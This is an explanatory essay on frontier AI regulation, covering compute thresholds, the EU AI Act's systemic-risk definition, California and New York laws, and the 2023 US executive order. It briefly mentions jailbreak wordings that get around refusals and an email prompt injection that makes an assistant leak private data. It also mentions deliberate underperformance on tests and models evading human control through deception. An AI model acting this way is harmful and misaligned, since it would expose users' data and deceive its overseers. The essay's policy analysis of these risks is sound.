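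GovAI's research covered a wider range of topics in 2025, but its papers did not return to the balance of 2020. Half of the papers listed that year were still about advanced models and their developers, and none was mainly about international politics. For 2026 GovAI planned to expand into society's resilience to AI, the use of AI by states and their armed forces, and the automation of AI research, while continuing to invest in risk management and threat modelling. GovAI's *Team* page now lists John Halstead, who had led the threat modelling team, as director of research.

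## The case for regulating the individual frontier model

The best-known argument for regulating individual frontier models is the July 2023 white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues. Its 24 authors worked at GovAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and various universities and think tanks. The paper starts from three problems that they think ordinary product rules cannot handle.

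### Unexpected abilities, weak safeguards and rapid spread

Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. A language model's overall error falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have appeared quite suddenly. Some researchers think these jumps partly reflect how people measure the skills. Even without jumps, prediction would be difficult because users also find new abilities after release. A test on the day of release can miss important abilities, since people later discovered that a model solves more problems if they ask it to reason step by step, and that access to a calculator or search engine improves it further.

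Known dangers are also hard to contain. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals. An attacker can hide instructions in an email that cause an AI assistant reading it to send out its owner's private data. The same ability can serve good and bad ends. A model that writes good advertising copy can write propaganda, and its developer may be unable to tell which it is doing.

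Finally, models spread. In 2023 the most advanced ones cost tens of millions of dollars to train but very little to run, so many more people could misuse a model than could build one. When Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted them on several websites within a week. Others can also steal a model before release or reproduce it from scratch, as a group of researchers did with DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 after about two years.

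Anderljung and colleagues conclude that rules for particular uses are not enough. A health regulator can supervise a hospital's software, but it has no control over a criminal who downloads the same model, and nobody can recall the copies. Regulators would have to act while a company is developing the model, before its release.

This conclusion depends on all three problems occurring together. A hidden ability matters much less if the developer can withdraw the model, and a leak matters little if the model is harmless. The case also rests on a forecast. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that existing models did not yet appear to have abilities that severely threatened public safety, but that the next generation might, and they asked governments to prepare.

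### Standards, visibility and enforcement

The proposed regime has three parts. Experts from industry, universities and civil society would write safety standards and keep revising them. Developers would report on their models to regulators, and the law would protect employees who disclosed dangers. Governments would enforce the standards through methods ranging from voluntary certification to fines and licences.

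A licence to release a model would resemble the approval a drug company needs before selling a medicine. Anderljung and colleagues also consider requiring a licence to develop a model, because a model can be stolen before release. They note that American law already puts special conditions on testing experimental aircraft and possessing certain dangerous biological agents. They would require licences only for the riskiest AI, and only if milder measures seemed inadequate.

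Under the standards, a developer would test each model for dangerous abilities and for how reliably people can control it, let outside experts examine it, and decide on release according to the results. The examples in the white paper show how this might work:

- A chatbot that can answer primary-school questions about biology needs no extra restrictions.
- An assistant that can help design vaccines, but can also predict which pathogens would escape them, needs safeguards such as identity checks on its users.
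- An assistant that can design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, and order its manufacture without help, should stay unreleased. Its developer should consider deleting it.

The developer would run a lighter version of the assessment after release, perhaps every three months, because users might have found new abilities in the model.

### Misuse, accidents and the rest of the portfolio

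Anderljung and colleagues restrict the proposal to severe risks to public safety "via misuse or accident", which leaves out structural risk. They also write that many risks and harms fall outside frontier regulation, which should be "only one part of a broader policy portfolio".

"Frontier AI Regulation" leaves structural risk out of its main argument, though its writers knew of the concept. Jess Whittlestone, one of the six lead authors, had co-written the 2022 clarification of structural risk, and the acknowledgements thank Allan Dafoe. The section on risk assessment warns that understanding a model's capabilities is not enough, and that regulation must also follow how they interact with "wider systems of institutions and incentives". The closing list of uncertainties includes the risks that licences concentrate power in the companies that hold them, that governments abuse their new authority,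 and that regulators come to favour an industry whose expertise they need.

None of the proposed safety standards measures competitive pressure or directly reduces it. The paper therefore gives the eclipse claim limited support, because it acknowledges structural risk but proposes rules about something else. That division of work is reasonable if somebody also addresses structural risk.

Company employees co-wrote the paper, which is another reason to read it with care. In a short summary, also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager call it "healthy" to suspect that these co-authors might bias the paper towards their employers' interests. Licensing could serve those interests by keeping out new competitors, although it would also give a regulator the power to stop a company's most valuable product.

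### Why a model is a convenient unit

Regulating individual frontier models has several practical advantages. Few companies can build one. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager expected the computing for future frontier models to cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so the rules would affect only a handful of well-resourced developers. A company usually makes a distinct decision to release a model, and a regulator can require tests before that. Examiners can put the same questions to two models and compare the answers. They cannot test a race between companies this way, and no single company is responsible for the race.

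*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a special category for the most advanced systems as one of the few concrete proposals that industry and government mostly supported. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that a rule aimed at the models with the most training compute automatically exempts small developers.

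### Calculating training compute

To apply such a rule, a developer has to estimate how many operations a training run will take. For language models a common approximation is

C = 6ND,

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (mostly the weights) and D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training data. For each token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

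Two historical examples fall on either side of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is below the threshold. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10²⁵, which is above that threshold but below the 10²⁶ one in President Biden's executive order.

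The developer chooses N and D before training begins, so it knows in advance whether the rule will apply. Outsiders can check this from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. Reaching 10²⁵ operations would take about 53,000 such chips for a week, or 4,400 for twelve weeks, and more in practice because chips seldom run at full speed. A cloud company can notice an order of that size without seeing the customer's data or model design.

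Heim and Koessler, then both at GovAI, consider compute the best available trigger for regulation. A company could deliberately do badly on a test, but one that uses less compute to escape regulation generally ends up with a weaker model. On their optimistic assumptions about prices, 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million, which few small laboratories could afford.

They also call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". More compute tends to mean fewer errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to mean more risk, but each of these relationships is imperfect. If the three correlations were, for illustration, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and each quantity affected the next in a simple linear chain, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 0.43.

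Heim and Koessler want the compute threshold to serve only as a first filter. A company whose model crossed it would have to notify the regulator, assess the model and take a few precautions. The necessary safeguards would then depend on the results, and the company could drop its precautions if the model turned out to be harmless. Heim and Koessler think most other AI rules, such as those on discrimination in hiring or on copyright, should not depend on compute.

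The threshold also has to change over time, but it isn't obvious whether it should rise or fall. The UK government's *Frontier AI* discussion paper cites research showing that better algorithms had roughly halved the compute needed for a given performance each year. At that rate, a capability that first takes 10²⁶ operations takes only 10²⁵ a little over three years later, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But there is reason to raise it if cheaper chips bring universities and start-ups over it, or if experience shows that models just above it are safe.

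### The summit at Bletchley Park

The frontier framing reached international politics within four months of the white paper. In November 2023 Britain invited about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society to Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants and the public, named two main concerns, misuse and loss of control. Loss of control meant dangers from advanced systems that people would want to align with their values, so it was mostly a kind of accident risk. The organisers left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international and domestic processes.

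British officials nevertheless described structural causes in some detail. Their discussion paper, published a week before the summit, did not represent government policy. It warned of a "race to the bottom" in which companies hurry and underinvest in safety, and a developer that adopted strict standards alone might fall behind. It also described how high costs, scarce talent and data from existing users could leave a few companies in control of the market. The paper listed both problems among the "cross-cutting risk factors" that could aggravate other risks.

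Governments' commitments mostly concerned models. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants considered misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing". Several countries and companies backed state-led testing of the next generation of models before release, and Britain announced an institute to carry out its part of the testing. A roundtable summary in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) repeats the white paper's concern about openly released models.

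Some participants objected that AI's effects on society might themselves be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality. Critics outside the summit distrusted the word "frontier". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reports a suspicion that companies liked the term because it directed regulation at future models and spared their current products. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, called it "an undefinable moving-target term".

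The summit is better evidence for the eclipse claim than the white paper, because the government chose an agenda that largely left out the race between companies. It kept to that agenda after its discussion paper had described the race. The summit does not show that the white paper caused this choice. The organisers said they had drawn on several definitions of frontier AI from companies and civil society. Participants also discussed common international standards and turning voluntary commitments into law, and either could ease competitive pressure if it bound every developer.

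### Reasoning models and later training

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Such "reasoning models" do better when they can compute for longer after the user asks a question, and C = 6ND does not count that computation. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the best-known critique of model-based triggers, uses the small version, o1-mini, as its main example. It beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A few months later another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-sized o1 in both subjects.

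Post-training has also grown. Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count only pre-training compute because later training usually added about 1 percent to the total and, with one exception, no more than about 14 percent. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by 2025 industry observers estimated post-training at 10 to 20 percent of all training compute, and that many expected the share to rise.

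A regulator who wants to count all the compute used to develop a model has to decide what to include when a developer uses one model to write training data for another, restarts a run that failed halfway, or lets a model keep learning after release. If American states decided differently, the same model could be subject to the law in one state and exempt in another.

As Caputo (2025) explains, when progress came from ever larger pre-training runs, regulators could see who was buying the chips and roughly predict how capable the next model would be. Rules that assume progress will keep coming from larger runs lose much of their value if it doesn't.

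Heim and Koessler foresaw that pre-training might become less important but expected any shift to be gradual. OpenAI released o1 only a month after the August 2024 version of their paper. The threshold still has some use as a first filter, because some kinds of post-training work better on larger models. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the most powerful new models to exceed today's thresholds anyway. They worry that many ordinary models will eventually exceed those thresholds too, and that regulators will spend scarce time on the wrong models.

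One alternative is to define the frontier by what models can do. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to direct federal experts to develop a definition that changes with the relevant capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a model's abilities are hardest to judge during training, when some of the precautions have to be in place. Developers would also have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought them under the law.

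### How models are used and combined

Even a perfect measure of a model would miss dangers that come from its surroundings. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with two models. One is a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and the other is much weaker but has that knowledge. Neither may seem very dangerous alone, but together they might be. Similarly, hundreds of small models working in parallel could be more dangerous than one large model, even if each is below the threshold.

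Regulating uses of AI instead of models creates other difficulties. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025, which covered AI that influences decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. A small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that a sympathetic court might have read the bill more narrowly. Their stronger objection to regulating uses is that users cannot detect or correct a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training.

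These examples still concern one company's models or one customer's decision, but many structural harms involve more people. In the earlier example, 101 voters follow one fairly accurate adviser. An examiner testing the adviser would find nothing wrong, and an inspector visiting one of the voters would find an improvement, because only the majority's verdict becomes less reliable.

### Regulating the company

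Ball and Ramakrishnan propose placing duties on the companies that build frontier AI. Their sample legal text would cover developers that spend more than $1 billion in a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI, a figure they chose only as an illustration.

American law regulates medicines largely product by product, because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. It regulates many financial firms as institutions, because a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. Some proponents of regulating AI developers as institutions think the developers are more like banks, since their models change constantly and need continual monitoring.

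A law of this kind could cover more than the properties of models, such as a stolen algorithm, an employee who sabotages safety systems, or a powerful model that a company uses only internally. It would also avoid arguments about when an altered model counts as a new one. The company would report on its models and systems at regular intervals, and again before any decision likely to greatly increase capability or seriously increase risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open whether the duties should stop at disclosure or go as far as constant inspections like those at nuclear power plants.

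The obvious way to evade such a law is to divide the spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat connected firms as one, and that with so few frontier companies this would be easy to spot. If models well behind the frontier can help someone make a biological weapon, many developers below the spending limit could build such models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to this problem.

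A month earlier, Bommasani, Singer and other academics (2025) had raised a related objection in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested. They advise against generic thresholds for developers. The Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small firm can build a very influential model, and even OpenAI and Anthropic have fairly few employees. A threshold based on size could also catch a huge company in another industry that is only trying out AI. These are strong objections to using head count or total revenue as a trigger. They apply less to spending on AI research, although a $1 billion threshold could still miss a developer that does well with less money.

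Like Heim and Koessler, Bommasani and colleagues would use training compute at most as a first filter. They advise legislators to decide what a rule is for and then pick a measure that fits. A rule meant to prevent misuse would use test results, while one meant to prevent disruption across society would use the extent of a model's use.

| Trigger | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
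| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | The developer can estimate it before training | It misses gains from computing at the time of use |
| Tested capabilities | Skill at finding software vulnerabilities | It is closer to the danger itself | The results come late, and developers may avoid looking |
| Company spending | $1 billion a year on AI research | It can bring all of a developer's activities under the law | It misses capable developers that spend less |
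| Number of users | Commercial customers of one model | It finds the models on which many people depend | Nobody knows the number before release |
| Type of use | Hiring or lending | It applies where people suffer the harm | Users cannot see what a model learned in training |

A law can also combine regulation of models and companies, because what triggers its duties and what those duties cover are separate decisions. Anderljung and colleagues mention in a footnote that a licence could cover either the activity or the entity. Ball and Ramakrishnan call it a sensible intermediate step to let one large model trigger duties for the whole company.

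### Whether company rules reach structural causes

Regulating the company rather than the model does bring some structural causes under the law, such as the pressure on an engineer who wants more time for testing but has no say over the release date. A regulator of the whole company could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, one option Ball and Ramakrishnan mention. Such an officer might have helped at Uber in 2018, where investigators found an inadequate safety culture.

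Ball and Ramakrishnan locate risk in "the developer's activities considered as a whole" but do not discuss how pressure from rival companies can lead to a race between developers. A simple game with invented numbers shows when a rule could slow such a race. Two companies share a market worth 10, and a company that rushes its model out without proper testing can expect to lose 2 from accidents. If both test properly, each gets 5. If only one rushes, it takes 8 of the market and ends up with 6 after accident losses, while its rival gets 2. If both rush, they split the market evenly and each ends up with 3. Each company does better by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush and get 3 instead of 5.

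Now suppose a law imposes a penalty of 2 for releasing a model without proper tests. Rushing alone yields 4 instead of 6, and rushing together yields 1 instead of 3. Whatever the other does, each company does better by testing, so both test and get 5. The penalty works equally well whether the law identifies the companies by their training compute or by their spending. It fails if one company falls below the threshold or operates where the law does not apply, because that company keeps rushing and takes most of the market.

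A rule about models can address a structural cause of risk. What a rule covers and requires matters more than whether it applies to models or companies. A rule about companies can miss a structural cause if, for instance, it requires each company to follow its own safety plan, because every company is then free to write a weaker plan when a competitor gets ahead.

Some American proposals would set common rules through an industry-wide body. The executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers, according to Lawfare. Critics fear that the industry would control it or that it would stifle development. Ball has suggested that governments license private bodies to oversee AI developers, according to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a post on LessWrong. If developers could choose among those bodies, the bodies might compete for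 them by offering weaker standards.

None of these arrangements does much about dependence on a single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan recognise that an attack on a system used by hundreds of millions of people and organisations could make countless other systems fail at once, and they propose that the developer monitor it continuously. A threshold based on the number of users, as Bommasani and colleagues suggest, would help a regulator find such a model. But the duties would still fall on its developer, and thousands of customers would still decide separately whether to rely on it.

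## Systemic risk as lawmakers define it

A law has to define the harm that its duties should prevent. The EU's AI Act calls this harm "systemic risk", a term European lawmakers had already used for banks and online platforms. Its meaning differs from law to law.

### Banks and platforms

In finance, systemic risk is the danger that a whole system breaks down, rather than one firm within it. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) traces one influential definition to research on the bank runs of the 1930s. After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU set up a board to monitor systemic risk, which the board's founding law defines as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the EU's internal market and the real economy.

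Suppose bank A has lent 12 to bank B, B has lent 12 to C, and C has lent 12 to D, and each bank has capital of 5 to absorb losses. If D fails and repays only half its debt, C loses 6, which is more than its capital, and fails too. If C then repays only half, B fails, and if B does the same, so does A. With capital of 7 each, C would survive and the failures would stop with D. An examiner who inspected only A would find a solvent bank with a loan to another solvent bank. The danger comes from thin capital and the links between the banks.

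The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 imposes special duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Their operators must assess and reduce four groups of systemic risk: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health and minors. They must examine the design of the service, including its recommendation algorithms. The duties apply whether or not the technology is advanced, and the harm need not affect a market.

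The DSA offers this open list instead of a definition. Critics cited by Hacker and colleagues fear that political pressure and bargaining with the platforms will settle what "systemic risk" means. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), cites an early analysis which found that the platforms, in their first assessments, had concentrated on what their users post and paid less attention to risks from their own design.

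### The AI Act's definition

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* gives the text of the AI Act's definition, which is in Article 3(65). A systemic risk has to:

- be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models;
- have a significant impact on the EU market;
- have that impact because of the models' reach, or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights "or the society as a whole";
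- be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from a model into the products that other companies build on it.

The third condition makes this definition broader than the 2023 white paper's focus on misuse and accidents. But a risk has to meet all four conditions, and the first ties it to what the most advanced models can do.

A separate provision, Article 51, determines which models are subject to the strictest rules. The rules apply to any model with high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes a model has once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria such as the number of business customers, so a model can come under the rules because it is widely used. Its developer must then "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", but only risks that meet the definition,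 including its first condition.

Hacker and colleagues consider three readings of the word "specific", which differ in how many risks count as systemic. The strictest requires a whole category of risk, such as disinformation, to be unique to the most advanced models. Very little qualifies under that reading, because older models can produce disinformation too. The loosest only requires the risk to come from abilities that advanced models happen to have, such as writing text, so a great deal qualifies. Hacker and colleagues would like a more open definition, but they conclude that the law supports the middle reading, under which a risk is systemic if the most advanced models make it significantly greater.

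Under that reading, a risk can qualify even if it is much smaller than one that doesn't. Suppose, for illustration, that discrimination causes 100 units of expected harm a year with older models and 102 with the newest, while help with cyberattacks causes 1 unit with older models and 10 with the newest. Cyberattacks would qualify and discrimination would not, although discrimination causes about ten times as much expected harm.

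Hacker and colleagues call it a conceptual error to tie systemic risk to the most advanced models. People have used image models well behind the frontier to make sexual images of others without their consent. A model could also lose its systemic-risk status when a better one appears, even if its use stays the same. Hacker and colleagues would define systemic risk by its effects, then limit the duties to certain models or companies as a separate and openly practical choice. That would be clearer, because a legislator could exempt small developers without implying that their models are harmless.

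A wider definition would have drawbacks too, because it would leave more to the regulator's discretion. Scholars they cite point out that computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers can model the same systemic risk in incompatible ways, with no agreed method for choosing between them.

The Act's introductory recitals, which guide interpretation but don't create duties, describe systemic risk more broadly than its definition does. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes Recital 110, which gives effects on democratic processes and on "public and economic security" as examples of systemic risk.

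### How six named risks became four

Developers needed more detail than this, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write a Code of Practice. Developers may choose to sign it as one way to show that they comply with the Act. Markus Anderljung, the white paper's first author, was one of the vice-chairs.

CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* dates the first draft to 14 November 2024. The draft named six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. This version came closest to a structural analysis. Under manipulation, it included declining trust in the media and knowledge that becomes too uniform or simple. Its scheme for describing risks allowed for harm that builds up gradually, runs in feedback loops or has no clear actor behind it.

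The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) named five risks, and automated AI research was now part of "loss of human oversight". Developers also had to consider a longer list, including economic stability, human agency and failures caused by "system-wide reliance on a small number of models".

The drafters said that in choosing the named risks they gave weight to harm that arrives quickly and to whether a developer can meaningfully assess the risk. Both criteria count against structural risks. A developer can test whether its model helps with a cyberattack, but not what will happen to wages when thousands of employers adopt its model and its competitors' models. It is reasonable not to give a company a duty it cannot carry out, but somebody else then has to assess the remaining risks.

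In the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters moved discrimination to an optional list, arguing that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws dealt with such risks better. CDT replied that those laws leave gaps. Most of the Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished AI systems rather than to the models inside them, and the DSA requires risk assessments from a model's developer only if it also runs a very large platform or search engine. CDT also cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against it. If that finding holds generally, some discrimination grows with a model's capabilities and would meet even the narrow definition.

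The final code, which DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates to 10 July 2025, names four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

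The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* uses the same four as its examples of systemic risk. The table shows the societal risks in the first two drafts and the final code.

| Societal risk | First draft | Second draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Developer must consider it |
| Loss of trust in the media, uniform knowledge | Mandatory, as part of manipulation | Not named | Not named |
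| Economic stability or security | Optional | Developer must consider it | Developer must consider it |
| Human agency | Optional | Developer must consider it | Not named |
| Reliance on a few models | Not named | Developer must consider it | Not named |
| Concentration of power | Not named | Not named | Developer must consider it |

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out what "consider" means in the final code. A developer first lists risks that could be systemic, drawing on examples that include economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk, including whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, and uses this analysis to decide which ones are systemic. Only those risks and the four named ones go on to the demanding stage, in which the developer writes scenarios, runs tests,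 estimates probability and severity, and withholds the model if the risk is unacceptable. A developer that regards falling wages as an effect of automation in general can exclude them before this stage.

The experts who chaired the drafting defended a narrow scope. In a statement published with the final text, they wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, because the Act's definition centers on the link to the most advanced models. They wanted the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier models. The code therefore supports the eclipse claim, though much of the cause is the first condition of Article 3(65), which the drafters could not change.

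Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act gave developers until August 2027 to bring models on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Enforcement also depends on staff, and the chairs had backed a call to expand the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people.

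### California and New York

American states define the harm by the number of casualties and the cost of the damage. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Its "critical harms" included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model commits with little human oversight. Other grave harms to public safety and security counted if they were of comparable severity. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely.

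Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. That month he asked for the expert report that Bommasani and colleagues published in June 2025. The report recommended transparency, protection for whistleblowers and the reporting of harmful incidents, but expressly left out AI's effects on labour and the environmental impact of data centres.

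Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, in September 2025, which relies mostly on disclosure. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". Since January 2026 the attorney general has been able to seek up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. SB 53 omits SB 1047's open-ended clause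 about comparable harms.

The single-incident rule alone excludes most structural harm. A thousand separate thefts of $10 million each would cause $10 billion in damage, but none would reach the threshold. SB 53 also doesn't count a fall in share prices as property damage, so a stock market crash like the one in 1987 would not qualify.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amended law sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than SB 53's, and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its requirements apply from 1 January 2027.

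| Law | Trigger | Harm threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Mass casualties or, for some harms, $500 million in damage | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | In force |
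| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | In general, more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Signed with amendments; not yet in force |

### Bans, high-risk uses and ordinary law

Rules for the most advanced models are only part of the law on AI. The AI Act also bans some practices, such as social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation, and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which it defines mainly by their use. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) lists education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and migration among the high-risk areas. A small, old model that ranks job applicants can therefore be high-risk even though a frontier model that writes poems is not.

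*Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, which analyses the draft law, explains that providers of high-risk systems must look for dangers that remain after they have met all the specific requirements, and reduce them to an acceptable level. In the final Act, CDT notes, this duty covers only risks that providers can reasonably reduce through the system's design or better technical information. The provider of a hiring tool, for example, can correct the tool's bias but has no control over how many jobs are available.

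Most AI systems fall outside these categories. According to the European Commission, the estimate during the Act's preparation was that 85 percent would have no duties under it. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission later proposed linking their start to the availability of standards and other support.

Older laws also apply to AI. Data protection law limits what companies may do with personal data, whatever software they use. Competition authorities can block mergers and punish companies that abuse a dominant position. In the EU, an employer planning collective redundancies must first consult workers' representatives, whether or not AI is the reason. These laws weaken the eclipse claim if it is meant to cover all law, because some of them deal with structure directly. Merger control, for instance, can stop a market from becoming concentrated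 even if no company has misbehaved. But most of these laws apply to one company's decision at a time. If a thousand employers each shrink their workforce by not replacing people who leave, they make nobody redundant, so none of them has to consult anyone.

### Three cases

Three cases can test how far the definitions extend. In each, the AI works and its users mean no harm. In the first, thousands of employers adopt AI and the share of national income that goes to workers falls. In the second, people come to rely on the same few chatbots, which are fairly accurate but make the same mistakes, like the adviser to the 101 voters. In the third, a government uses AI to track a rival's missile launchers, and the rival puts its nuclear forces on higher alert.

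| Law | Falling labour income | Weaker shared knowledge | Less secure nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk in finance | Counts only if it threatens the financial system; no duty for AI developers | Counts only if, for example, it sets off a bank run; no duty for AI developers | No duty |
| Digital Services Act | No duty | Duty for very large platforms and search engines | No duty |
| AI Act, most advanced models | Developer must consider economic security, and do more only if the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities | The same for democratic processes; full duty only for manipulation | No duty for purely military systems |
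| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| AI Act, bans and high-risk uses | Duties for tools used in hiring and dismissal, not for the overall effect | Disclosure of deepfakes, but nothing on reliance | No duty for purely military systems |
| Competition, labour and data law | Consultation on collective redundancies | Merger control might preserve competing sources | No duty |

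A fall in labour income is the most borderline case of systemic risk under the AI Act. More capable models can do more kinds of paid work, so a developer could reasonably conclude that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. It would then have to estimate how much its own model adds to that risk. If ten similar models are on the market and employers can easily switch, withdrawing one would barely affect wages, so each developer could truthfully report a negligible contribution even to a large fall.

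The DSA best fits harm to shared knowledge because it covers even unintended harm to civic discourse. But the duty falls on platforms and search engines, so a separate chatbot may not be covered. When a search engine builds a chatbot into its results, the AI Act generally presumes that the DSA assessment is enough. Hacker and colleagues argue that the assessment is enough only if it covers the search engine and the chatbot together. For Bing, that would include how Microsoft's addition of AI changes what people find and how many of them see the model's errors.

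The nuclear case falls almost entirely outside these laws. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and SB 53 excludes lawful activities of the federal government. The Code of Practice and SB 53 cover nuclear risk only where a model helps with a weapon or an attack. If better tracking frightened a state into launching first, the deaths would far exceed any threshold in the American laws, yet the model would have done none of the things on California's list. Stricter laws on AI products would not help much, because no legislature can bind a rival's armed forces. Limiting what rival militaries do would take an agreement between governments, such as the one Geist and Lohn suggested.

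## The 2023 US executive order and its repeal

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 combined a rule about frontier models with many instructions on AI's effects on society. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025. The order's history is a useful test of the eclipse claim. If rules about models crowd out attention to society, the rule about models should have outlasted the rest.

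An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal government. It can direct agencies, but it cannot impose a duty on a private company unless Congress has passed a law that allows this.

### The duty to report on large models

For models, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can support national defence. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's text in the Federal Register, defines this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three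 examples, all cases of misuse or accident: helping non-experts obtain weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

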